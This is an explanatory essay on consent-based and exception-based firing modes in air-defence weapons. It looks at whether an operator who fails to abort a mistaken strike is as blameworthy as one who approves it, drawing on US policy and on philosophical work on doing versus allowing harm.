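# Consent-based and exception-based weapon modes: is failing to abort a strike as blameworthy as approving it?

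## How consent-based and exception-based firing modes work

Weapons that use computers to find and track targets often leave the final decision to fire to a human operator. In consent mode, the weapon fires only if the operator approves, while in exception mode it fires unless the operator aborts in time. Armed forces have used both modes for decades, mostly in air defence, where a crew may have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile.

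When the computer picks the wrong target and someone dies, an investigator can point to a person who approved the strike if the weapon was in consent mode, but in exception mode the operator may have done nothing. People disagree about whether that makes the operator less to blame, and about whether exception mode moves responsibility to the commander, who chooses the mode and the rules for its use, or to the designers, who build the system and its interface.

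### The steps of an engagement

An engagement starts when a radar picks up an object. Software joins the successive echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position, height, speed and heading. It then classifies the track, partly by comparing the flight path with stored profiles of missiles and aircraft, and partly by sending a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft answer with a transponder. If a friendly aircraft's transponder has failed and the aircraft is descending fast towards the battery, the software can mistake it for a missile.

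If the software classes the track as a threat, it assigns a weapon by working out which launcher can reach the object and how long the battery can wait before an intercept becomes impossible. Suppose a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second is 40 kilometres away when the software classifies it. It will arrive in 40 seconds. If the interceptor must launch at least 20 seconds before that, the crew have at most 20 seconds for the next step, authorisation. After launch, the crew can sometimes still stop the attack, because some interceptors will destroy themselves in flight on command, though cannon shells won't.

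All of these steps except authorisation can run identically in the two modes, and even at authorisation the difference is small. In either mode, an operator who wants to fire can do so, and one who decides against firing in time can prevent the launch. The modes differ in their default, which is what the system does if the operator does nothing. It holds fire in consent mode and fires in exception mode. The veto window is the time that exception mode allows for stopping the shot, from the system's announcement of the engagement to the last moment at which the operator can abort.

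Commanders have a practical reason to accept firing as the default. Suppose a battery's software identifies 1,000 objects as threats during a war, of which 980 are missiles and 20 are friendly aircraft. Suppose the operator is too busy or too slow to respond to one in ten and judges the rest correctly. In consent mode, about 98 missiles get through unopposed and the battery fires at no friendly aircraft. In exception mode, it fires at every missile and at about two friendly aircraft. The numbers of unopposed missiles and friendly aircraft fired at rise in proportion as the operator falls further behind, so the gap between them widens in a mass attack. Exception mode looks much worse with poorer software or over an airfield full of returning jets. The calculation also assumes that people catch errors equally well in both modes, which is an empirical question and far from obvious.

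Several fielded systems offer both modes. The US Army's Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic setting, in which the operator must order each engagement, and an automatic one, in which the computer engages unless the operator intervenes. Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, has more settings. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, describes them in *Army of None* (2018). In most of them, a sailor must take some action before the ship fires a missile. In Auto-Special, the ship fires automatically at any tracked object that fits parameters the crew has set, unless the crew stops it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a final defence against missiles, can also wait for a command or fire automatically. Its range is so short that the crew has only seconds to veto an engagement.

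### Levels of automation and "the loop"

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, placed the two modes next to each other on a ten-level scale in their work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anybody. Consent mode is level 5, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. Exception mode is level 6, where the computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it.

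When Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, they replaced "plenty of time" at level 6 with a restricted time for the human to veto before automatic execution. This change is bigger than it looks, because the veto is all that separates level 6 from level 7, at which the computer does the job and tells the human afterwards. A veto window of half a second would satisfy the later wording, but nobody can read a radar display that quickly, so the crew would in effect only be told of a launch. Exception mode therefore covers a range of arrangements, and when the window is very short, the operator has little practical power to abort.

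Military writers also use the terms "management by consent" and "management by exception". The second term comes from business, where it describes a manager who leaves routine work to subordinates and hears only about unusual cases. Aviation researchers adopted both terms for cockpit automation. The business analogy is a little misleading for weapons. A good subordinate notices an unusual case and brings it to the manager, but software that has misclassified an aircraft as a missile gives no sign that anything is unusual, so the operator has to find the exception unaided.

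Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend management by consent for weapon control. They argue that an operator who must approve each action has to stay engaged, and so is less likely to take the computer's answer on trust. They make an allowance for situations in which almost no time remains, the same situations that lead air-defence commanders to choose exception mode. Their recommendation is a design argument, and although they propose a testbed for studying such decisions, they report no results from one.

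The most familiar terms describe a human as in, on or out of "the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes the usual definitions from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. A weapon with a human in the loop delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does so with no human input or interaction. By these definitions, consent mode puts the operator in the loop, and exception mode puts the operator on it.

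DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should stop describing people as "in" or "on" the loop, because which term applies depends on the process being described. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car in front. Similarly, an air defence commander who switches a battery to exception mode at dawn is in the loop for the decision to activate it, but may be asleep when it fires. Writers also disagree about what the terms mean. Cowen and Williams define a human in the loop as a user with complete control to start or stop the automation, so an operator with a working abort button might qualify.

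The terms "consent mode" and "exception mode" avoid most of this trouble, since anyone can check what a weapon does when the operator does nothing. But if an operator approves a group of ten tracks with one press and can then call off individual shots, it is debatable which mode the tenth shot was in.

### The American definitions

American policy makes a slightly different distinction, based on whether an operator selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is classed as operator-supervised if operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

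Consent mode normally makes a weapon semi-autonomous. The computer may find and identify targets, alert the operator to them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. Exception mode normally makes a weapon operator-supervised, but not always. For example, an operator might select a particular flight of enemy aircraft and let the computer choose when to fire, with a button to call off the shot. This is exception mode because the weapon fires unless the operator stops it, but the weapon still seems semi-autonomous under the directive because a person selected the target. Just Security, a law and policy site, published a complaint in July 2026 that people routinely conflate the two official categories.

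*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the directive's definition functional rather than physical because it concerns the human's role in targeting and ignores what the weapon is made of. The same launcher can fall into either category, depending on its setting. The Pentagon treats a weapon with both settings as autonomous for purposes of approval, so senior officials must ordinarily approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that the targets are materiel. An air-defence battery guarding a base against missiles fits that description well, so exception mode is an ordinary part of American policy in that setting.

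The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not require a human in the loop, though people sometimes describe it that way. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. It nowhere distinguishes between an operator who approves a bad shot and one who lets it proceed.

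These definitions date from January 2023 and may not last. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also called for a review every year afterwards. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary about the risk that a rapid update posed to American and allied personnel. He also asked about safeguards if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. By early December there was no sign in the news of a new version, so the 2023 text was the latest publicly known, though the Pentagon may have issued another without publicity.

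### Two batteries and one mistake

A fair comparison of the modes has to hold everything fixed except the default. In a hypothetical example, two air-defence batteries have the same equipment, training and orders. At each one, the software has classed a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, much as a Patriot battery's software did before the battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The operators see identical displays and each has 20 seconds to decide. Both displays show an airspeed too low for that type of missile, which a careful operator would have time to notice.

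The first battery is in consent mode, and Operator A presses "approve". The second is in exception mode, and Operator B does not press "abort". In each case, the battery launches one interceptor and the pilot dies. The cases are alternative versions of the same event, so neither operator can blame the other's missile. Nobody can recall the interceptor after launch. If recall were possible, A might both approve the shot and fail to stop it.

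"Does not press abort" could describe several quite different people.

The willing B has read the display, believes the track is a missile and wants it shot down. B watches the countdown and does not abort, because this gets the same result that A gets by pressing a button, and B would have pressed that button at A's console.

The undecided B has noticed the low airspeed and is still trying to make sense of it when the 20 seconds run out, so the weapon fires without B having decided that it should. Hesitating for as long at A's console would have saved the pilot, because A's weapon fires only if A approves.

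The inattentive B is not watching, has formed no intention about the aircraft, and may not even know that the system has announced an engagement. How much B is to blame depends a good deal on why B was not watching. B may have been dozing, or working a second console on a commander's orders.

If operator A is undecided or absent, the weapon does not fire. But A could press "approve" by reflex, without reading the display. This careless A is a better match for the inattentive B than a deliberate A is. Comparing a deliberate A with the inattentive B varies the operator's state of mind as well as the firing mode, so if A seems more to blame, the difference in state of mind may be the whole reason.

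### Doing, allowing and being to blame

Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm, which is causing it, from allowing harm, which is failing to prevent harm that one could have prevented. Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm, while someone who has a rope but walks past a drowning swimmer allows it. A seems to do harm and B to allow it, though philosophers could dispute this because B's job is to supervise the weapon that B fails to stop. Even if B only allows the death, one would still have to show that allowing it is less bad than causing it.

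Knowing what caused the launch does not settle who is to blame. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) treats causal responsibility as a separate category that applies to volcanoes and AI-controlled robots as well as human beings, and argues that such robots cannot be morally responsible for anything they do. On this account, the computer at the second battery is causally but not morally responsible for the launch. How much of the moral responsibility falls on B remains open.

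Approving a shot is wrong if the operator should not have approved it, and failing to abort is wrong if the operator should have aborted. Blameworthiness applies to the operator rather than to the act or omission. An operator is blameworthy if reproach would be fitting, which depends on what they knew or should have known and how much control they had.

Whether a strike was wrong and whether the operator is to blame are separate questions. Suppose an enemy had forged every reading on the display, including airspeed. By approving, A would still kill an innocent friendly pilot, but hardly anyone would blame A. (Philosophers who tie wrongness to the available evidence would also deny that A did wrong.) Now suppose B is convinced that the track is a friendly pilot, has a grudge against that pilot and lets the countdown run, but the track turns out to be a real missile. Shooting it down was right,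 but B is still seriously to blame for being willing to let the pilot die.

Legal liability is also distinct from blame. A person is liable if a court can convict them or order them to pay under the applicable law. A criminal court may require proof of intention or recklessness, so B could deserve blame for careless inattention and still go unpunished. A government may also compensate the pilot's family for a death that was nobody's fault.

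## The view that failing to abort is as bad as approving

On this view, an operator who fails to abort a wrongful shot is as much to blame as one who approves it, provided that both knew the same things, wanted the same things and could have prevented the shot equally easily. If their states of mind differ, they may not be equally to blame. Some philosophers reach this view by denying that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Others think that doing harm is often harder to justify, but still have grounds for blaming both operators equally.

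### Two drownings and two consoles

The best-known argument comes from medical ethics. In 1973, the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but accepted that doctors could stop extraordinary treatment of a dying patient. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, replied that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. To test this, Rachels wanted two cases that differed only in whether someone killed or let die, so that nothing else could explain why one seemed worse than the other.

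In Rachels's example, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom he sees the boy slip, hit his head and land face down in the water. Jones watches, ready to hold him under if he comes round, but the boy drowns without Jones doing anything. Rachels thinks that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and that "I only let him die" would be no defence. Most killings seem worse to people than most cases of letting die, but Rachels thinks this is because murderers usually have worse motives than doctors who let patients die.

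The two batteries allow a similar pair of cases. Suppose both operators know that the track is a friendly aircraft, and both hate the pilot. A presses "approve". B lets the countdown run, ready to launch manually if the software drops the track. B's plea that he only let it fire is about as weak as Jones's. We can remove the malice by supposing instead that both believe the track is a missile, because both overlooked its low airspeed, and that B is still ready to launch manually. They made the same mistake and wanted the same launch, and it is hard to think of anything B could offer in mitigation that A could not.

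The method helps less with the other two Bs. The undecided B has no obvious counterpart, because an A who stays undecided does not fire. The inattentive B's counterpart is the careless A, but people may judge this pair differently. Some may feel that a button that launches a missile demands special care, while others may feel that exception mode demands more, because only the operator can stop a launch caused by a software error.

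Even the bathtub pair has critics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out several of their replies. Frances Kamm asks what we could make each man give up to undo the harm. Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith if that would somehow bring the child back, but not to kill Jones. Perhaps people do see a difference between the two men and miss it when they ask who behaved worse. This doesn't show that Smith is more blameworthy, though, because people can owe different amounts for equally bad behaviour. If two drivers are equally drunk and only one knocks down a wall, only that driver owes money for it.

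Scott Hill objects that the cases are not matched, because Jones could choose between killing and letting die while Smith could only kill. Hill adds the case of a man who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway, and judges this man worse than either Smith or Jones. The equivalent at the second battery is a B who launches manually with 17 seconds left on the countdown. This B seems a little worse than one who lets the countdown run, because launching early removes 17 seconds in which somebody might have noticed the airspeed. If the missile would launch at the same instant either way, pressing the button seems to add very little to B's blame.

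A more serious objection is that Rachels generalizes from one pair of cases to all of them, which Shelly Kagan (1988) called the additive fallacy. A single pair with no moral difference proves that killing is never worse than letting die only if killing, when it matters at all, adds the same amount of badness in every case. But moral factors may combine in other ways. Suppose that a wrongful death brings 10 units of blame, minus any excuse, and that an excuse counts half as much for doing harm as for allowing it. Smith and Jones have no excuse, so both get 10. Two exhausted operators with an excuse worth 4 get 8 for approving a strike and 6 for failing to abort it. The numbers are invented, but the case of Smith and Jones can't show whether blame works like this, because neither man has an excuse.

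Pairs of cases that favour the other side are also easy to build. Woollard (2023), in *The New Trolley Problem*, describes Bob, who has a poisonous snakebite and must reach hospital at once. In one version, a boulder blocks the road and Bob pushes it down a slope, where it crushes a trapped man called Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob drives on instead of stopping it with his car. Woollard assumes that Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder. If the bathtub case proves that doing harm is never worse than allowing it, Bob's case proves just as well that it always is. A supporter of equivalence therefore has to argue about operators directly rather than rely on the bathtub case. The two honest operators who misread the same display are better evidence than Smith and Jones, because they are much more like the people an investigation would have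 to judge.

### What the default changes

Jonathan Bennett agreed with Rachels's conclusion but distrusted the method of comparing two villains. In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) wrote that when "the seas of wickedness are running so high", people cannot trust themselves to notice a small moral difference. He instead tried to work out exactly how doing differs from allowing, and then asked whether that difference could matter.

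Bennett describes a vehicle on a slope above a cliff and three ways John could be involved in its crash. John might push it over. It might already be rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and John might kick the rock away. Or it might be rolling freely, and John might leave a nearby rock where it is. Bennett then considers every way John could have moved at the time, including standing still. In the first two cases, only a small share of these movements would lead to a crash, so Bennett calls John positively instrumental in it. In the third, almost all of them would, because only a few would put the rock in the vehicle's path, so he calls John negatively instrumental. He offers this distinction as a cleaner version of the everyday contrast between doing and allowing.

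Each group contains infinitely many movements, so Bennett compares the groups by how specific the descriptions are, rather than by counting. Drifting north-east at five miles an hour and drifting south-west at seven are equally specific, given the same margins of error, so they make up equal shares of the possible movements. For each kick that would get the rock into place, there is an equally specific kick that just misses. Walking off, sitting down and waving make up a much larger share, so the rescuing movements are a tiny part of the whole.

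At A's console, the pilot dies only if A makes one of the few movements that press "approve", while at B's, the pilot dies unless B makes one of the few that press "abort". So A is positively instrumental in the death and B negatively. Changing the default only swaps the number of possible movements that lead to the pilot's death with the number that lead to survival. Bennett thinks this obviously can't affect blame. If someone's conduct led to a disaster, it is no excuse that most of the other things they could have done would have led to it too.

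Bennett thinks the burden of avoiding the harm does matter, and he includes pain, difficulty, expense and even boredom in it. An order to do something is usually more burdensome than an order not to do something, because it leaves fewer ways of obeying. Being confined to Liechtenstein, for example, is a heavier burden than being banned from it. He thinks this partly explains why people judge omissions more gently, but the gentler judgment has no basis where avoiding the harm is equally easy.

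Pressing "abort" is hardly more trouble than not pressing "approve" for an operator who has already decided. But an unsure B has to reach a conclusion before the countdown ends, and B has to stay alert for every announcement over an eight-hour watch. A can spare a friendly pilot without doing either. By Bennett's own reasoning, then, B deserves some allowance only when aborting in time was hard.

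Counting movements has some strange results. Henry is in a sealed room full of fine metallic dust. If he keeps perfectly still, dust will settle on a circuit and set off an explosion, and any movement would prevent it. Bennett has to class Henry's stillness with pushing the vehicle, though most people who discuss the case think Henry merely allows the explosion. The same problem would arise at the second battery if an engineer replaced B's abort button with a sensor that cancelled the shot whenever B moved. If B sat still through the countdown, that would now count as positive instrumentality instead of negative, even though B behaved no differently.

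Bennett's measure can also classify a plain killing as an omission. Frances Howard-Snyder describes an assassin, Sassan, who shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits to do it if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could save Victor only by turning the gun on Baxter. Nearly everything Sassan could do ends with Victor dead, so by Bennett's measure Sassan only failed to save him. Bennett replied that Baxter would have killed Victor slightly later, but the example can be changed so that Baxter would have killed him at the same instant. The same problem would arise in a consent-mode battery if a deputy approved every strike that A took no action on. A could press "approve" and still, by Bennett's measure, only have failed to prevent the launch.

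In *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, Pruss (2020) points out that moving at more than half of one's top speed would count as negative too, since it takes up more than half of the available space (seven-eighths in three dimensions).

Bennett stood by his verdict on Henry. He argued that people associate stillness with allowing because stillness is so rarely the only route to an outcome. But he conceded in *Negation and Abstention* that he might be using the wrong measure. If the options were measured by their difficulty, for example, it might be less obvious that the distinction has no moral weight. This leaves a gap in his argument, because if the number of possible movements is not what separates doing from allowing, its irrelevance to blame proves little about whether they differ morally. The point about difficulty doesn't rely on that number, and it is also the part an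 inquiry could apply, by asking how hard it was for this operator to stop this shot.

### Equal blame without equal justification

*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) also supports blaming B as much as A, although Quinn thought Bennett was wrong about the distinction between harmful action and harmful inaction. Quinn argued that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction, because rights against interference are stronger than rights to help. But he distinguished how much it takes to justify a harm from how bad the harm is when nothing justifies it.

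Quinn's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a break-in. You have a right against the police entering your home without your permission, and a similar right against other people. The right against the police is easier to override, yet an unjustified break-in by police is, if anything, worse than one by ordinary citizens. Quinn thinks this is because blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily a right can be overridden.

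The difference in justification would matter if, for example, the software had bundled a friendly aircraft with six real missiles heading for a crowded base, and the operator could only accept or reject all seven shots together. Someone who follows Quinn might require more lives to be at stake before A may approve the bundle than before B may let it proceed, at least if B's silence counts as inaction. In the original example, however, the pilot's death saves nobody, so neither operator has any justification, and it makes no difference that A would have needed a stronger one. If Quinn is right about blame, it depends on what each operator was trying to do and how much harm each should have expected, and A and the willing B are the same in both respects.

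This argument is harder to reject than Rachels's and Bennett's because it doesn't require anyone to give up the belief that killing is worse than letting die in cases like Bob's. But it relies on Quinn's claim about blame, which the break-in example illustrates more than it proves. A critic could accept what Quinn says about the police and still hold that people who kill bear a special stain.

### When silence counts as firing

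Quinn also thought that one can kill without moving. In his example, you are on a train to rescue five people who will otherwise die, and you see someone trapped on the track ahead. You could pull the cord to stop the train, but by the time the track was clear it would be too late for the five. Quinn argued that if you let the train continue so that it will take you to the five, you kill the person on the track. You control the train and want it to go forward, which makes you complicit in what it does. If you had left the cord alone for an unrelated reason, and would not have minded someone else pulling it, you would only have allowed the death.

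The willing B fits the killing version closely. B can stop the launch, wants the weapon to fire at this particular track and stays silent so that it will. B does not want to kill a friendly pilot, and the passenger on the train doesn't want to crush anyone, but both want the machine to do what turns out to be lethal. If Quinn is right, the willing B has done harm just as A has, so it doesn't matter here whether allowing harm is less bad than doing it.

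The undecided B, by contrast, has not settled on wanting the launch, and might have been relieved if a colleague had pressed "abort". The inattentive B has no intention about this aircraft at all. Having switched on the battery and trusted it, B arguably has a standing wish that it fire at whatever it classifies as a missile, but that is very different from choosing to allow a particular shot. So Quinn's train does not show that either of them killed the pilot.

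Woollard accepts that people can do harm through objects while remaining inactive, but doubts that control and intention are the right test. Suppose a log is rolling downhill towards your enemy, and you could block it with a large stone but don't, because you want your enemy hurt. You have some control and you intend the harm, yet you seem merely to allow it. Now suppose you are driving, the car skids towards a pedestrian, and you are too distracted or frightened to swerve. You don't intend the harm, but people would still treat you as having done it. Woollard explains this by arguing that a driver is so closely identified with the car that it counts as an extension of the driver's body.

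This matters for the Bs whom Quinn leaves out. If a battery's operator is like a car's driver, then the undecided B resembles the frightened driver and the inattentive B the distracted one, and both do harm. If the battery is more like the log, even the willing B may merely be allowing the harm. Unlike a passer-by on the hill, B has a post at this weapon and a control made for stopping it. But B does not steer. The software found the aircraft, misidentified it and started the countdown, and a car seldom does anything comparable.

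Woollard compares two journeys to hospital, one with a human driver and one without. In the first, a trolley is carrying a passenger who will die if it stops, and an innocent person is trapped on the track ahead. The driver must stop, even though carrying on would require no action, and the best explanation seems to be that carrying on would be doing harm. In the second, a driverless car is taking the passenger down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped, and it can only stop or drive over the pedestrian. Surely it ought to stop too. Woollard concludes that constraints against doing harm must apply in some form to what driverless cars do.

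That tells engineers how the car should behave, but not who has done the harm if it drives on. Woollard thinks existing ideas may not settle this, because nobody has quite the relationship to a driverless car that a driver has to an ordinary one. Society may need conventions about when a person counts as doing what the machine does. Treating drivers as doing what their cars do may already be partly a convention, and Woollard thinks that once such a practice is in place, the moral constraint really does apply.

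Woollard writes about cars, but the reasoning applies fairly naturally to weapons. An armed force could adopt the norm that whatever an exception-mode battery fires counts as fired by the operator on watch. Operators would know this in advance, and would find it harder to blame the machine afterwards. Not every such convention would be reasonable, as Woollard recognises about cars. If the veto window were half a second, for example, this norm would treat operators as having carried out launches that they could not have stopped.

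### Whether the operator could have aborted

Miller bases the operator's responsibility on the duties of the job, without having to decide whether B does harm or allows it. Someone who had a duty to do something and failed to do it is responsible for the failure. How much an operator can be responsible for depends on what that person could realistically have done, and Miller uses this to distinguish three kinds of human-on-the-loop weapon.

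With some weapons, the people in charge have enough time and information to make a reasonably reliable judgement about each target and each shot. The second battery is one of these, since B has 20 seconds and the display shows the airspeed.

Other weapons are used against so many attackers that only a machine can pick targets and fire quickly enough. Nobody can assess each shot, and Miller does not think morality requires it. The operator can still stop the whole process just before it begins or at any time while it runs. Miller says an operator who fails to override it "as required" is morally responsible, and so is one who overrides it in violation of the procedures. One risk he has in mind is that the machine will mistake an ally's fighters for the enemy's.

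The hardest weapons to assess are those used against a single attacker too fast for human judgement, with civilians close by. The operator can physically press the override but has no time to make an informed decision first, so pressing it would be little better than a guess. Miller calls the choice to deploy such a weapon an acute moral dilemma and holds the commanders who make that choice responsible for the outcome.

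Miller states the rule about failing to override in connection with mass attacks, but it should apply at least as strongly to an operator who can judge every shot, so B cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that the machine fired. The rule doesn't quite establish that B is as bad as A, since Miller also holds that someone can be responsible for something without being blameworthy for it. It also doesn't absolve anyone else, because he thinks operators and commanders can be jointly responsible.

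How much the inattentive B is to blame depends on whether B had a real chance to override, which Miller calls a "practicable" one. An operator who was looking at a phone had that chance and is in much the same position as the careless A. An operator whose commander had ordered them to run two consoles at once may not have had it.

The undecided B's case depends more on what the job required. Suppose the standing orders are to let the weapon fire unless the track is clearly friendly, because a missile could kill hundreds of people at the base. B has doubts about the airspeed, and the shot goes ahead, as the commander wanted. An A with the same doubts and the same orders would have pressed "approve", and seems no more blameworthy than B. Now suppose the orders are to hold fire when in doubt. An A who approves despite having doubts does seem more blameworthy than B, but only because A knowingly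 broke the orders, while B may have been trying to obey them and run out of time.

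## The view that failing to abort is only allowing harm

On this view, Operator A kills the pilot and Operator B lets the pilot die, and killing is harder to justify than letting someone die. B may still deserve serious blame. Supporters claim only that B deserves less blame than A would if both knew and wanted the same things.

Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) began the modern debate about the difference between doing and allowing harm. Foot later pointed out that hardly anyone thinks spending money meant for Oxfam on a winter coat is as bad as murdering someone for the price of the coat. Woollard's survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, argues that without some such difference, morality would have to change radically. It would either let people kill to protect their own projects or require constant sacrifice to save strangers'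 lives. Few people want either, which is a good reason to keep the distinction, but it doesn't tell us whether an operator who doesn't abort a strike does harm or only allows it.

### Foot's four relations

Foot thinks people trace a death to a particular sequence of events, and she distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how someone's conduct relates to that sequence. On her account, people do harm if they initiate the sequence, or sustain it when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they enable the sequence by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it, or forbear to prevent it, meaning that it is already under way and they could stop it but don't.

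When A reaches for the button, nothing is yet moving towards the pilot. If the fatal sequence starts with the launch, A initiates it. If it started when the software misclassified the aircraft, A sustains it, because it would have ended there without A's approval. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (Woollard 2008) describes a similar case. A rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork, with someone trapped in one branch, and Jones reaches in and pushes the rock into that branch. Jones didn't start the rock rolling but still seems to bring about the death. So even if the computer started the sequence, A does more than allow the pilot's death.

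The launch countdown at B's battery is already running when B gets the chance to act. B could stop it and doesn't, so on Foot's account B only allows the pilot's death.

In Foot's view, a person can do harm by failing to act. An actor who fails to turn up, for example, spoils the performance rather than merely allowing something else to spoil it.

Foot's account also handles a case that Bennett's measure got wrong, the consent-mode battery where a deputy approves every strike that A does not. Woollard resolves a similar case, about a pair of assassins, by looking at the sequence that actually killed the victim. At this battery, that sequence began with A's approval, and the deputy's sequence never started.

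Quinn thought that Foot's account went wrong where no threat exists yet. In his example, a man always fires up his elderly neighbour's furnace before the fuel runs out. One day the man rushes off to save five friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. The man seems only to allow the death, although the neighbour was in no obvious danger when he left. The same puzzle arises if B walks out an hour before the aircraft appears, because there is no countdown yet for B to stop. Woollard replies that the order of events doesn't matter, provided the person's conduct is not part of what kills the victim. On this view, B still only allows the death by walking out, though deserting the console may well be worse than hesitating at it.

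Supporters should avoid a quicker argument for the same conclusion. If both consoles were unattended, A's pilot would live and B's pilot would still die, so it looks as if only A affected the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bennett, who called this kind of reasoning a muddle. An absent operator has no conduct to judge, but B was present and could have saved the pilot. Failing to do so is very different from having nothing to do with the death.

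### Why the sequence might matter

Woollard's version of the account distinguishes facts about someone's conduct that are part of the fatal sequence from those that are only conditions for it. In Bennett's example of the vehicle on the slope, John's push is part of the sequence, but the absence of a rock or tree in the path of a vehicle that is already rolling is only a condition. Woollard calls the facts that can make up a sequence "substantial". Facts about what is absent usually aren't substantial, so B's not pressing "abort" is normally only a condition, while A's approval is part of the sequence.

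The distinction between doing and allowing harm still needs a moral justification. Quinn argued that a man's body is not really his own if other people may destroy it whenever they stand to gain more than he loses. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this doesn't show what is special about rights against harm, since one could just as well give precedence to rights over the upper half of the body. Woollard tries to answer this objection by describing two ways of imposing on people. Doing harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim. Requiring everyone to prevent every harm would intrude on the rescuers, by putting their bodies and belongings at other people's disposal. Woollard argues that people need protection from both, so morality forbids doing harm but often permits allowing it.

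Kamm points to two features of letting die that can make it easier to justify than killing. First, the victim loses only life that they would have had with the agent's help at that time. Second, the alternative to letting the victim die is to interfere with the agent. The first feature distinguishes the operators fairly well, because A's pilot needs no help from A to stay alive, while B's pilot will live only if B steps in once the countdown starts.

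Her second point hardly applies, because the only interference is requiring B to press a button that B is there to press. Woollard's point about rescuers has the same weakness. It makes sense for a passer-by with plans of their own, but B is already obliged to pay attention until the watch ends. The better argument for the asymmetry is that the pilot's claim not to be killed is stronger than the pilot's claim to be saved.

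All of this concerns justification, and Quinn thought that blame depended much more on motive and expected harm. But justification and blame are harder to separate when operators are honest, because whether they are to blame for a mistake depends partly on whether they had enough evidence. Suppose that a missile will kill one person at the base if it gets through, and that killing someone counts three times as heavily as letting someone die. An operator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the track is a missile. If A approves the strike, there is a 40 per cent chance of killing a pilot, which is as bad as allowing 1.2 deaths. If A holds fire, there is a 60 per cent chance of allowing a death, which counts as 0.6. A should therefore hold fire, and would have to be more than 75 per cent sure before approving. If B's choice is between allowing one death and allowing another, B has to be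 only more than 50 per cent sure, and so would be right not to abort on the same evidence that makes it wrong for A to approve.

This is probably the best argument for blaming B less, but it doesn't reduce the blame on an operator who knows that the aircraft is friendly. If both operators overlooked the low airspeed and felt certain that the aircraft was a missile, both thought they had more than enough evidence, and the most one can say is that A should have looked harder. The argument also awkwardly implies that a commander could lower the standard of evidence for killing the pilot just by changing the setting.

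### When approving only removes a barrier

In *Causation by Disconnection*, Schaffer (2000) argues that a cause need not have any physical connection to its effect. One of his examples is a gun. In many guns, a catch called the sear holds back a coiled spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, and the spring uncoils and fires the bullet. The shooter only removes an obstacle and supplies none of the force that fires the bullet.

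A consent-mode battery could easily be built so that the software prepares everything for the launch except for one last check, which the "approve" button clears. With this design, A removes a barrier by pressing the button. Foot calls this enabling and counts it as allowing, so A and B both merely allow the pilot's death, and the asymmetry disappears. It would also be odd if A's blame depended on whether an engineer had wired the button to send a signal or to lift a block, when A had no way of telling which.

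Philosophers disagree about whether removing a barrier to harm counts as doing harm or only allowing it, partly because different examples prompt different judgments. In one of Jeff McMahan's examples, someone leaps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and the jumper's enemy pulls the net away. The enemy seems to kill the jumper. In another, your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to give a tenth of your income to save lives in a poor village, and you phone to stop the donation. You seem only to let people die, although you too have removed something that would have saved them.

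Quinn and Bennett class every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the harm comes about through something the person did. On this view, A does harm however the engineer wired the button. But the phone call to the accountant also becomes a killing, which is hard to accept. Quinn said his account might need special amendments for such cases but never explained what they were.

Samuel Rickless takes the opposite view and treats every such removal as allowing harm. He thinks that malice distorts people's judgment of the enemy with the net, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five other people would only be letting the jumper die. He does not extend this view to a hangman who opens a trapdoor, because nothing was threatening the condemned man until then. A missile in its launcher is much like the noose before the trapdoor opens, so even Rickless could accept the asymmetry and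 say that A initiates the fatal sequence.

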